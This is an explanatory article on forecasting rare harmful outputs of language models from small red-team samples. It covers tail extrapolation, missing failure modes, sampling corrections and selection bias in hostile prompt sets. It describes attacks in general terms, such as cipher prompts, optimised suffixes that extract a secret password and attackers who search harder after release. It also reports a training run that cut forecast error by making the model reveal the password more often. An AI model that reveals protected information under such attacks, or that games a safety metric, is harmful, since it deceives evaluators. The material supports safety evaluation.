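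For each type of behaviour, Jones and colleagues also drew ten random sets of ten questions and calculated the mean, geometric mean and minimum of the ten probabilities for every system prompt. The two methods did about equally well on these combined scores, possibly because the scores vary more smoothly between system prompts than answers to a single question do, so ordinary system prompts are a better guide to extreme ones. The score-normal model had the lower absolute error (0.06, compared with 0.07), and the Gumbel-tail method had the lower log error (0.10, compared with 0.14). The score-normal forecast was still too low in 80% of cases, compared with 22% for the Gumbel-tail forecast.

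For the share of system prompts that made the model prefer the misaligned option, the average log errors again differed widely, at 1.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 4.10 for the score-normal model.

### Dividing a red-team budget

A forecast can also help a red team decide how to spend its computing budget. Jones and colleagues considered whether to generate attack prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same budget might buy 50,000 prompts from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. Sonnet's prompts may be better on average, but Haiku has ten times as many chances to produce an exceptional one. The red team tests a small sample from each model, forecasts the highest failure rate each would reach within the budget, and chooses the model with the higher forecast.

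The forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time across 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price ratio. Always choosing the model that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time. When the actual highest failure rates differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The upward bias may have affected these choices. It grows with the length of the extrapolation, and the cheaper model's forecast always extrapolates further because the same budget buys more of its prompts. The bias should therefore favour the cheaper model, and correcting for the rank term might improve the results.

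### How far the results extend

In the tests of the highest failure rate, the largest extrapolation was by a factor of 900, from 100 prompts to 90,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would be a factor of one million. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. However, even a slight bend in the tail could cause a large error over that distance, and their experiments can't rule out such a bend. To check the forecasts, they needed deployment sets small enough to measure in full, so an evaluator could have tested those prompts directly.

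All the target models came from one developer, and each substance's prompts in the main experiment came from one instruction. The forecasts also had no uncertainty intervals, which the paper lists as future work. This is a serious gap because the forecasts are usually accurate to within a factor of ten but sometimes wrong by a factor of thousands, and an evaluator who sees only a single number can't tell whether it is one of the accurate ones.

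Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise using hand-written sentences as a stand-in for harm. They instead estimated the probability of any harmful response to each of 7,725 reworded requests, then used 30% of the requests to predict the highest rates among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and they used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so they did not test extrapolation to much larger sets.

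### Later tests and uses

The Gumbel-tail method appears to have had only one independent test, which gave less encouraging results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They did not repeat the experiment on hazardous substances because that would have meant releasing potentially dangerous material.

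With fit sets of 44 prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with a median of 28 across models. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. The actual highest probability was 55 times the forecast for the smallest Gemma model, 5 times for the next size up and 246 times for the largest.

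These forecasts erred in the opposite direction from those of Jones and colleagues, which were usually too high. The prompts came from different sources, and real users write a wider variety than one model following one instruction. The fit sets also differed in size. Here the line is fitted to the top ten of 44 prompts, almost a quarter of the set, so it describes fairly ordinary prompts. Choosing each model's worst deployment size also makes the errors look larger than they would at a typical size.

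A related test by Schwarzer and Niekum suggests that the size of the fit set affects both the size and the direction of the forecast error. They used the smallest Qwen3 model, a similar measure of offensive openings and deployment sets ten times as large as the fit sets. In the same units as the rank term, the average forecast was too low by 2.5 with fit sets of 1,000 prompts, too high by 0.4 with 5,000 and too high by 3.4 with 25,000.

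Schwarzer and Niekum also fine-tuned models to make the forecasts more accurate, using the forecast error as part of the training objective. One version of this training, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on held-out sets of the toxic WildChat prompts. The training requires measured failure rates for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it is most useful to a developer who expects to make many forecasts from small samples later.

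Other recent papers mention the forecasts without testing them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates of very small probabilities could be inputs to the method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites the forecasts as a reason to study rare behaviour. It also describes a deployment simulation OpenAI uses to estimate how often behaviours occur on realistic prompts, and notes that the simulation loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

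There is no well-known case of a developer basing a release decision on such a forecast. Anthropic's summary of Jones and colleagues' work includes no example of a system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) or risk report that used one.

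## Kinds of failure that the sample does not contain

On toxic WildChat prompts, Gumbel-tail forecasts from small fit sets were too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. One possible cause is a kind of prompt that often causes failures but is too rare to appear in the fit set. For example, the fit set might consist of direct requests and role-play, while one user in 10,000 writes in a cipher that the model's safety training never covered. This kind of prompt is called a rare mode, and the remaining prompts are called the bulk. Even a fit set that represents the bulk perfectly can give a useless forecast if it contains no prompts from the rare mode.

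### The chance of missing a rare mode

Suppose that a fraction ε of prompts belongs to the rare mode. Each random draw misses the mode with probability 1 − ε, so all m prompts in the fit set miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The n deployment prompts include at least one from the mode with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The two sets are independent, so the chance that the mode is missing from the fit set but present in deployment is

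(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] ≈ e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−nε)).

With 1,000 test prompts, 100,000 deployment prompts and a failure mode that occurs on one prompt in 10,000, the first factor is e^(−0.1), or 0.905, and the second is practically 1. The evaluator therefore has about a 90% chance of missing a mode that occurs in deployment. The table shows the same calculation for other modes.

| Share of prompts in the mode | Expected number in the fit set | Expected number in deployment | Chance that only deployment contains the mode |
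|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,000 | below 0.01% |

The test prompts here are already a random sample of the deployment distribution, so only a larger sample would be less likely to miss a rare failure mode. For a 95% chance of including at least one prompt from a failure mode that accounts for one in 10,000 prompts, the sample needs about 30,000 prompts. If there are ten such modes, the 1,000 prompts used to fit the distribution will miss about nine of them on average.

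Schwarzer and Niekum call the resulting error the occupancy term. When the fit set contains only ordinary prompts, the forecast error is

(forecast − highest ordinary score) − (highest rare-mode score − highest ordinary score),

where both highest scores come from the deployment set. The second bracket is the occupancy term, and it counts as zero if the mode's highest score is below the highest ordinary one. Suppose the forecast for the worst prompt is a failure rate of 8%, the worst ordinary prompt in deployment has a rate of 5%, and the worst prompt from the mode has a rate of 60%. The forecast is slightly too high for ordinary prompts but too low by a factor of 7.5 for the deployment as a whole. The occupancy term can only push a forecast down, whereas the rank and curvature terms can push it either way.

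A missing mode also affects the chance of at least one failure. If the mode makes up one prompt in 10,000 and its prompts have a failure rate of 50%, they will produce about five failures in 100,000 responses, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

### Why a better fit does not help

Two models could behave identically on ordinary prompts but differently on prompts written in cipher, where one almost always refuses and the other complies nine times in ten. If the fit set contains no cipher prompts, both models have the same measured failure rates, so any forecasting method will give both the same forecast, which must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

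This argument applies to every method in the previous sections. Replacing a lognormal with a generalized Pareto distribution, or fitting 50 scores instead of ten, changes how the evaluator extends the bulk's tail but adds no information about the missing mode. Resampling the fit set to get a margin of error doesn't help either, because every resample contains only prompts from the original set.

The argument depends on the assumption that failure rates on ordinary prompts reveal little about failure rates in a failure mode missing from the sample. If models that are weak on role-play also tend to be weak on ciphers, an evaluator with data on many models could learn that relationship, but only from tests that included ciphers.

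Calibration has the same limitation. An evaluator who has compared many earlier forecasts with full deployment-sized sets can fit a correction of the form α × forecast + β. If a missing mode made the earlier forecasts too low by similar amounts, the correction will remove the average error. However, Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the error varies with how many rare prompts happen to arrive and how dangerous the worst of them is. A forecast based on ordinary prompts stays about the same in all these cases, so a correction based on the forecast alone cannot account for the variation.

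### When the mode is barely present

Whether the fit set contains the mode depends on mε, the expected number of prompts from the mode in that set. When mε is far below 1, the mode is usually absent, and the forecast describes only the bulk. When mε is far above the number of scores used for the fit, and the mode has the highest failure rates, those scores will usually all come from the mode. The line then describes the mode's tail, with the usual rank and curvature errors. If the fit uses ten scores and the mode makes up one prompt in 10,000, this second case requires well over 100,000 test prompts, more than the deployment set in the example.

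Forecasts are least stable when mε is around 1. In the worked example for the Gumbel-tail method, the ten highest of 1,000 failure rates run from 0.7% to 6.6%, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 44%. If one prompt in 1,000 belonged to a mode whose prompts all have a failure rate of 30%, the true one-in-100,000 level would still be 44%, because it comes from the ordinary prompts. But the forecast would depend on how many prompts from the mode are in the fit set.

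| Prompts from the mode in the fit set | Chance | Forecast for the worst of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 44% |
| 1 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 18% | 97% |

A single prompt with a failure rate of 30% is so far above the other nine that the fitted line rises much too quickly. If the mode's rates had instead reached 99%, a forecast of 44% from a fit set without the mode would have been too low. An evaluator who sees one or two isolated high scores should therefore look at what those prompts have in common and test more like them before trusting a line fitted to them.

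### Signs of missing modes in real conversations

With real prompts, it is hard to tell whether a forecast failed because the sample missed a mode or because the tail bends smoothly. Schwarzer and Niekum give one example with the small model Qwen3-0.6B and 2,300 toxic WildChat prompts. They used 250 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability, among the other 2,050, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The actual highest was 3.2%, about 60 times the forecast, although the second set was only eight times as large as the first.

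This case was chosen to illustrate a large error, but the typical error over 200 random splits of the same prompts was also large, a factor of about 30. The highest deployment scores lay far above the fitted line. Either a rare mode or a tail heavier than exponential would produce that pattern.

Forecast errors at different sample sizes can provide another clue that a rare mode of failure exists. In the test of offensive openings, the forecasts went from too low to too high as the fit set grew. A rare mode could explain this, since small fit sets would miss it and larger ones would include it. But with a larger fit set, the line is also fitted to a different part of the tail, where the curvature may be different, so the reversal doesn't prove that a rare mode exists.

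A rare mode may also exist for one score but not another. For instance, a request to repeat a word thousands of times may produce an extreme response length but an ordinary toxicity score. Finding no sign of a rare mode for one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that other behaviours lack one.

### Two experiments with a planted mode

Schwarzer and Niekum built two tasks in which they controlled how common a mode was, so they could test forecasts when that mode is usually missing from the sample. They then tried to remove the forecast error by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small fit set and a large deployment set, measured how far the Gumbel-tail forecast was from the highest deployment scores, and adjusted the model to reduce the error.

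The first task was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B. A system prompt gave the model a one-word password and told it never to reveal it, and each user prompt tried to extract it. The failure rate was the probability that the model's next token was the password. Most prompts came from four families of moderately effective attacks. The rare mode consisted of prompts ending in 24 tokens that a search program had optimised to make the model reveal the password. These made up 0.32% of the prompts, or three in each set of 935. A random fit set of 44 prompts contains none of the three about 87% of the time, leaving all three in the other 891.

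Before training, the average squared forecast error was 3.08 in log-probability. If the logarithms are natural, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about six. Errors were much larger in a version of the game with a stricter system prompt. In one split of the prompts for one password, three deployment prompts had failure rates above 10%, and the forecast was too low by ten orders of magnitude. That split was unusually bad, but the typical error for the same password was still more than five orders of magnitude.

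The second task used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent had to cross an 8-by-8 grid to a goal within ten steps. Common layouts had no traps, while rare layouts, about 0.15% of them, were full of traps. The score was the agent's regret, or how far its expected reward fell short of the best possible. Each fit set had 96 layouts, and each deployment set had 1,920. The formula above gives about an 82% chance that the fit set contains no rare layouts but the deployment set contains at least one.

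The table shows how much each approach reduced the squared forecast error on passwords and layouts that Schwarzer and Niekum kept out of training. Direct risk training means training the model simply to fail less.

| Approach | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for accurate forecasts | about 60-fold | 14-fold |
| The same, with calibration | about 75-fold | 52-fold |
| Direct risk training | below 6-fold | 15-fold |
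| The same, with calibration | below 6-fold | 26-fold |
| Calibration alone | below 6-fold | 6-fold |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction means the typical error shrank by a factor of about eight, and a 14-fold reduction means it shrank by a factor of less than four. In the gridworld, direct risk training did just as well until calibration was added, so most of the evidence for training on the forecast error comes from the password game.

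The gain also depended on how bad the original forecasts were. In a first run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.44. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that training was too short and that the model revealed the password almost every time on many prompts, which left little forecast error to remove. After they strengthened the system prompt and generated new optimised attacks, the squared error fell by a factor of at least 131 at all four model sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

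Neither experiment shows that the training protects against a kind of failure nobody has thought of. The held-out passwords were new, but the attacks on them were of the same kinds used in training, including the optimised ones. In another test, Schwarzer and Niekum drew fit sets only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment sets from the others. This raised the squared error before training from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, about as much as without the mismatch, but this training required examples of the deployment attacks.

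### A predictable tail may still be dangerous

One objection to this kind of training is that it could improve the forecast by making the model worse, since a model that fails on every prompt is perfectly predictable. When a forecast is too low, raising the failure rates on the fit-set prompts corrects it just as well as lowering the failure rates on the deployment prompts.

The objection has some experimental support. In one run without safeguards, where the split between fit and deployment sets was fixed, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of revealing a held-out password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

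Schwarzer and Niekum respond with a mask that, for each prompt, allows updates that would lower the score and blocks those that would raise it. When a forecast is too low, training can then no longer raise the fit-set scores and has to lower the deployment scores instead. With the mask, the highest probability of revealing a held-out password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, about as much as with direct risk training.

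Even with the mask, an update that lowers one prompt's failure rate can raise another's, because all prompts share the same model weights. The paper therefore recommends measuring both the forecast error and the risk after training. Its gentler form of training, which is meant to keep each failure rate close to its original value, also made some prompts riskier. For one held-out password, 33 of 935 prompts became riskier, although the highest failure rate in the set fell from 38% to about one in 77,000.

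Training could also lower the measured score without making the model safer. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so a model might learn to reveal the password later. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, 170 of those only after the first token. The trained model revealed it in none. Training went worse at first on WildChat, where the models stopped giving coherent replies. The researchers fixed this by changing where the training penalised departures from the original model.

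### Sampling by type

An evaluator who suspects that a rare mode exists can avoid relying on chance to find it. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides prompts into types, called strata, and takes a separate sample from each. If type h makes up a share w of deployment, its contribution to the overall survival function is w times its own survival function:

S(x) = w₁S₁(x) + w₂S₂(x) + … .

Suppose one deployment prompt in 10,000 will be in cipher. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of containing any. The evaluator instead tests 900 ordinary prompts and 100 cipher prompts, and finds that half of the cipher prompts have failure rates above 30%. If practically no ordinary prompts exceed that rate, the share of all deployment prompts that exceed it is 0.0001 × 0.5, or one in 20,000. A deployment of 100,000 prompts should contain about five with failure rates above 30%.

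Stratifying can remove the need to extrapolate. In this example, the failure rate that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds is the rate that one cipher prompt in ten exceeds, provided that ordinary prompts remain well below it. The evaluator can estimate it from around the tenth-highest failure rate among the 100 cipher prompts, without assuming a shape for the tail.

This approach requires a new assumption about the weights, meaning how common each type of prompt will be. If cipher prompts turn out to be one in 1,000, the expected number of prompts above 30% rises from five to 50. The one-in-100,000 level moves from the 90th to the 99th percentile of the cipher prompts, where an estimate from 100 prompts is much noisier. When nobody knows how common a type will be, the evaluator can report the results for each type and show how the total changes with the weight.

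Strata can also help with grading errors. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines a few human labels with many automatic grades, and corrects the automatic grader separately in each stratum because its accuracy may vary with the type of input. Taking a weighted average of the corrected estimates gives narrower confidence intervals than applying a single overall correction. The method estimates averages rather than extreme percentiles, but a grader that handles ciphers badly would distort both kinds of estimate.

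When a suspected failure mode has no clear boundary, the evaluator can use importance sampling. This means drawing prompts from any distribution Q that favours likely failures, as long as the probability of each prompt is known under both Q and the original distribution P. Each result has weight P/Q, so a prompt that Q makes 100 times more common counts for a hundredth as much. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this approach to estimate very low error rates. Its method starts with one sampling distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the inputs that fail.

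A very small value of Q can give a single prompt an enormous weight, so the method mixes some draws from P into the sample. If a tenth of the draws come from P, no weight can exceed 10. Those draws are also the only protection against missing a failure mode outside the regions where Q is concentrated, because the search moves towards failures already found and may never reach a kind of prompt that has not yet produced any.

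Oversampling carries a risk that extrapolation avoids. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. This risk matters little when the failure is an offensive word, but much more when an agent has access to real systems.

### Estimating the share of unseen types

Stratifying works only for failure types that the evaluator has listed. Jones and colleagues leave it to future work to model whether a test set captures the behaviour of the tail. Ecologists have a partial answer from the similar problem of estimating how many animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet seen.

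The Good–Turing estimate uses the species that appear exactly once. If f₁ species appear once among m observations, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new species is about

f₁/m.

We can see why by setting aside one observation at random. Its species is missing from the rest only if that species appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such an observation is f₁/m. The estimate needs no assumption about how common each species is.

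*STADS* (2018) applies this idea to software testing. Testers often use a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs to search for errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how to sort these inputs into species by how the software handles them. If no input has caused an error so far, the first one that does will belong to a new species, so the Good–Turing estimate is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause an error. The same approach can forecast how that chance would change if the testers generated more inputs.

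For a language model, the species would be types of prompt. Suppose an evaluator sorts 1,000 test prompts by topic and style of attack, and 12 types appear only once. The next prompt then has about a 1.2% chance of belonging to a type that the test did not include, and a deployment of 100,000 prompts should contain about 1,200 of them. For a cautious figure, the evaluator can add 1.2 percentage points to the forecast share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a given threshold. This assumes that every prompt of an unseen type exceeds the threshold.

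The limit used in software testing does not apply directly. The model can fail on a prompt of a familiar type even after many safe responses, so the estimate covers only the risk from unseen types. It also doesn't show how often the model will fail on those types, since the 1,200 prompts could all be harmless questions about unusual hobbies.

The result depends heavily on how the evaluator defines a type. If the types are very narrow, almost every prompt is the only one of its type, and the estimate approaches 100%. If they are broad, prompts in cipher might count as ordinary chemistry requests, and the estimate would miss them. Fuzzers can sort inputs by which parts of the program run, but there is no equally natural way to sort prompts.

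Even when failure modes are well defined, 1,000 prompts are too few to reliably detect one that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The smallest Good–Turing estimate above zero is one in 1,000, so an estimate of zero is compatible with several missing modes this rare. The estimate is therefore more useful for showing that a test set is incomplete than for showing that it is complete.

Developers can keep observing a model after release, when the number of prompts is no longer a constraint. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts as queries arrive, which would also make the forecasts less sensitive to changes in how people use the model. A failure mode that occurs once in 10,000 queries would very probably appear within the first 30,000. The developer would then have to recognise it before someone found a prompt that triggers it and began sending that prompt repeatedly.

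## How adversarial selection of prompts breaks the extrapolation

A random sample can miss a rare mode by chance, and many red-team test sets aren't even random, because the team kept the prompts that worked, improved on them, or removed those whose failures the developer had already fixed. A curve fitted to such a set describes a mix of prompts that may never occur after release, so the forecast can be badly wrong even when the curve fits well.

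### Five ways to collect hostile prompts

Every prompt comes from a generator, which may be a person, a search program or a language model with a fixed instruction. The table lists five situations that evaluators often fail to distinguish. The last column gives the error due to selection, excluding the rank, curvature and occupancy terms.

| Where the prompts come from | Assumption that fails | Direction of the error |
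|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a fixed generator | None, for that generator | None |
| Prompts kept because they caused a failure | Same distribution | Too high for the generator |
| Prompts found by a search that learns from earlier results | Independence and same distribution | Too high for random draws, usually too low for a longer search |
| Prompts left after the developer patched known failures | Same distribution | Too low |
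| Attackers who adapt after release | Same distribution | Usually too low |

The extrapolation can work with hostile prompts. Jones and colleagues drew theirs independently from one instruction, so the assumption held for that generator. They discarded prompts that contained the key word of the answer, but this filter depended only on the prompt's text and applied equally to the fit and deployment sets, so the result was just a slightly different generator. A filter that depends on the model's responses is a problem because it favours prompts according to the quantity that the evaluator wants to forecast.

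Selection can also affect the decision to make a forecast. A fit set of 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of containing none at or above the one-in-1,000 level. A developer who forecasts only after a reassuring test will often be using one of these unusually mild fit sets, so the forecasts will be lower on average than forecasts made after every test.

### Keeping every prompt that fails once

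Suppose a red team draws prompts at random, samples one response to each and builds a test set from the prompts that produced a failure. A prompt with a failure rate of 10% is then 100 times as likely to be included as one with a rate of 0.1%. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. Surveying passengers about how full their bus was produces the same bias, because fuller buses have more passengers to survey.

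For a lognormal, we can work out the effect exactly. Let y = log p, using natural logarithms, and suppose that y is normally distributed across the generator's prompts with mean μ and variance σ². Among the kept prompts, the density of y is proportional to the original density times the chance of keeping the prompt, which is p = eʸ. Multiplying the two adds their exponents:

y − (y − μ)²/2σ² = μ + σ²/2 − (y − μ − σ²)²/2σ².

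Only the last term on the right depends on y, and it is the exponent of a normal density with mean μ + σ² and variance σ². The failure rates of the kept prompts are therefore also lognormal, with the same spread on a log scale and a higher median.

*Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) derives this result differently, by treating the lognormal as the limit of a product of many simple factors. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) points out that matching the moments (the averages of p, p², p³ and so on) only suggests the result and doesn't prove it, because other distributions have exactly the same moments as a lognormal.

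In the running example, the median failure rate is 0.1%, and the standard deviation of its base-10 logarithm is 0.8. In natural logarithms, σ is 1.84 and σ² is 3.39, so selection multiplies the median by e^3.39, or about 30. The kept prompts therefore have a median failure rate of 3%, which only one in 31 of the generator's prompts reaches.

This calculation doesn't cap failure rates at 100%. About 2.8% of the shifted distribution lies above that limit, and the last column of the table excludes that part.

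| Percentile | Generator | Kept prompts, from the formula | Kept prompts, without rates above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 90th | 1.1% | 32% | 25% |
| 99th | 7.3% | 216% | 78% |

The correction is small for most prompts. A lognormal fitted to the kept prompts would have a median of 2.6% instead of 3.0%, and a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 0.8.

A goodness-of-fit test has little power to detect the selection, because it compares the shape of the data with the shape of the fitted curve, and the kept prompts are close to lognormal. The limit at 100% makes their distribution slightly lopsided, but a test with 200 prompts would usually not detect this. Taking new samples for each kept prompt corrects its measured rate, but the set still contains too many prompts with high rates.

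The size of the error depends on how many responses the team sampled per prompt during screening. With s responses, a prompt with failure rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)ˢ chance of failing at least once. This chance is roughly proportional to p for low rates but levels off at 1 for high ones. In the example, screening with 100 responses keeps 21% of the prompts, compared with 0.5% for a single response. The median failure rate of the kept prompts is then about 0.8%, which is eight times too high rather than 30 times, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.6.

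This also affects the Gumbel-tail method, although that method uses only the highest failure rates. If the screen samples one response per prompt, it keeps almost every prompt whose failure rate is close to 100% but only about one in 200 prompts overall. These high-rate prompts are therefore about 200 times as common in the test set as in the generator's output. If one in 1,000 kept prompts exceeds a given failure rate close to 100%, only about one in 200,000 of the generator's prompts does.

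An evaluator who tests only requests on which a single earlier attempt succeeded weights each request by p, its success probability per attempt. If p follows a Beta distribution, this weighting raises α by 1 and leaves β unchanged. In the forecasting method of Feng and colleagues, a true α of 0.3 means that each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of unbroken requests. The evaluator would find an α of 1.3 and predict that each tenfold increase divides that share by 20.

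### Comparing models on prompts that broke one of them

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B have the same lognormal distribution of failure rates, and a red team collects prompts on which A failed once. On these prompts, A's median failure rate is 30 times its true value. B's log-mean rises by ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each model's log failure rates and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, B's median rises by a factor of about 5.5, so A looks more than five times as dangerous as B even though they are equally safe.

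Developers often build test sets from failures of an earlier model, so a new model can appear safer than the old one without any real improvement. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about relative safety are based on comparisons between attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. Testing both models on the same prompts doesn't avoid that problem if one model's failures determined which prompts were in the test.

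### Keeping the worst of several draws

Red teams also rank prompts and keep the best attacks. Suppose that each prompt in the fit set is the worst of k random draws. Such a prompt has a failure rate below x only if all k draws do, so if a share S(x) of the generator's prompts exceeds x, the share among the kept prompts is

1 − (1 − S(x))ᵏ ≈ k · S(x),

where the approximation holds when k · S(x) is small. The one-in-n level of the kept prompts is therefore about the one-in-kn level of the generator. If k is 50, the 99th percentile of the kept prompts is the generator's one-in-5,000 level. Even their median is the generator's one-in-73 level.

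If the tail is straight, keeping only the worst of every k prompts raises log survival by log k everywhere but doesn't change the slope of the Gumbel-tail line. The scores still lie on a line, so the fit looks as good as before. In the worked example for that method, the generator's one-in-100,000 level is 44%, but an evaluator with 1,000 prompts that are each the worst of 50 would forecast 74%.

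Whether 74% is wrong depends on who sends the prompts. The table relies on the tail staying straight, which becomes less plausible further down.

| Each of the 100,000 deployment prompts is | Matching level of the generator | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1 in 100,000 | 44% |
| The worst of 50 draws | 1 in 5 million | 74% |
| The worst of 5,000 draws | 1 in 500 million | 91% |

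The 74% forecast is too high for people who send the first prompt they think of, about right for attackers who search as hard as the red team did, and too low for attackers who search harder.

### Searches that learn from earlier results

Many attack programs change a prompt slightly, see how the model responds, and build on the changes that worked. Each new prompt depends on the ones before it, so the prompts aren't independent draws, and a prompt found late in the search comes from a different distribution than one found early.

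Suppose a search produces three batches of prompts of equal size, with median failure rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and a standard deviation of 0.8 in base-10 log units within each batch. A lognormal fitted to all three has a median of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1.14, which is larger because the fit treats the search's improvement between batches as variation between prompts. Its 99th percentile is 46%, but the true 99th percentile is 0.7% for the first batch and 73% for the last. The fit therefore matches neither batch, and a fourth batch would probably have even higher failure rates.

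Software testers call this problem adaptive bias. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new parts of a program and alters them to generate more, so its chance of reaching any given part changes as it runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimated the remaining risk, because they assume that the chance of finding a specific error stays constant when it actually rises during the search. An engineer who stopped testing when the estimated risk fell below the limit might have needed to search for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk did.

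The bias tends to shrink as the search runs out of new discoveries. In one example in *STADS*, the bias was obvious during the first 48 hours of fuzzing but shrank over time. A search that has almost stopped improving resembles draws from a fixed distribution. But a search for prompts can stall before it finds a new kind of attack, so a stall doesn't prove that the search has finished improving.

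### Near-copies of one successful prompt

Red teams that find a working prompt often write many variations on it. The variations have similar failure rates, so they add much less information than the same number of independent prompts. For example, under the standard correction that Kaur applies to templates, 1,000 prompts in families of 50, with a correlation of 0.8 within families, are equivalent to about 25 independent prompts.

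The effect on a tail fit can be worse than this average suggests, because variations on one successful prompt may supply all of the highest scores. In the worked example, the ten highest scores should run from −1.6 to −1.0. If they instead come from ten variations on one prompt and run from −1.05 to −0.95, the fitted line is almost vertical, and each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds only 0.1 to the predicted highest score. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then 12%, when the true level is 44%. If a few near-copies score far above unrelated prompts, the predicted score will rise too quickly as prompts are added, and the forecast will be too high.

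The natural remedy is to keep one prompt per family, chosen at random, since keeping the most effective one would select the worst of several draws. Even then, the set represents families rather than individual prompts, so the forecast applies to new families.

The choice of unit can matter a lot, as a related problem in software testing shows. The Good–Turing estimate counts items that have appeared once, and a single test run can reach many parts of a program for the first time. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) constructs an example in which the hundredth run raises the number of parts reached exactly once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Counting the runs that contain at least one such part gives 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, this change cut the median error to a fifth. The dependence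 in the data was between items within a run, not between runs, so the result supports counting by independent unit but doesn't show how well that works for near-copies of prompts.

### Prompts left after a patch

Developers fix the failures they know about, typically by training the model to refuse the prompts that caused them or by adding a filter. If they then forecast from the remaining prompts, they leave out the part of the sample with most of the information about the tail.

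Suppose the developer in the worked example patches the ten prompts with the highest failure rates and fits the Gumbel-tail line to the next ten, which have rates between 0.3% and 0.6%. In this fit, the eleventh-highest of the original prompts counts as the worst of 990, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 falls from 44% to 2%. If the patch blocks only the exact prompts it was written for, new prompts are practically as likely to fail as before, and the true level is still 44%.

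A good patch also stops similar prompts from causing failures, so the true level after patching could be well below 44%. The old test set can't show how far below, because its prompts are either ones the developer fixed or ones that rarely caused failures to begin with. Retesting all the old prompts on the patched model doesn't solve this, because the model may have learned to refuse these particular prompts without becoming safer in general. The developer needs to draw new prompts from the same generator and measure their failure rates on the patched model.

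### Attackers who adapt after release

Even a perfect sample of earlier attacks can become outdated, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, because attackers may adapt to the model. For example, they may search longer, so that each prompt they send is the best of more attempts. If a share λ of deployment prompts are each the worst of k draws and the rest are single draws, the number of prompts above a high failure rate is multiplied by about 1 − λ + λk. With λ at 1% and k at 50, the factor is 1.5, and the one-in-100,000 level in the worked example rises only from 44% to 48%. With λ still at 1% and k at 5,000, the factor is 51 and the level rises to about 75%, so a small group of attackers can account for most of the tail if they search long enough.

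Attackers may also share what they find. If 1,000 people copy a prompt with a failure rate of 44%, the highest failure rate in deployment stays the same, but the copies alone will produce about 440 failures. So a forecast of worst-query risk could be correct even if forecasts of aggregate risk and behaviour frequency were far too low.

Finally, attackers may invent a kind of prompt that the red team's generator would almost never produce. Adjusting for search length does not account for such a missing mode.

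Adaptation usually makes forecasts too low, since attackers have little reason to switch to less effective prompts. But a forecast will be too high if the developer based it on a skilled red team and most real attackers turn out to be careless.

### What optimised prompts can show

An evaluator can search for failures directly, using a program that optimises the prompt until the model fails. A single success proves that the failure exists, with no assumption about distributions. If the developer has promised that no prompt can make the model reveal a certain piece of information, one counterexample disproves the claim and gives the developer a specific failure to fix.

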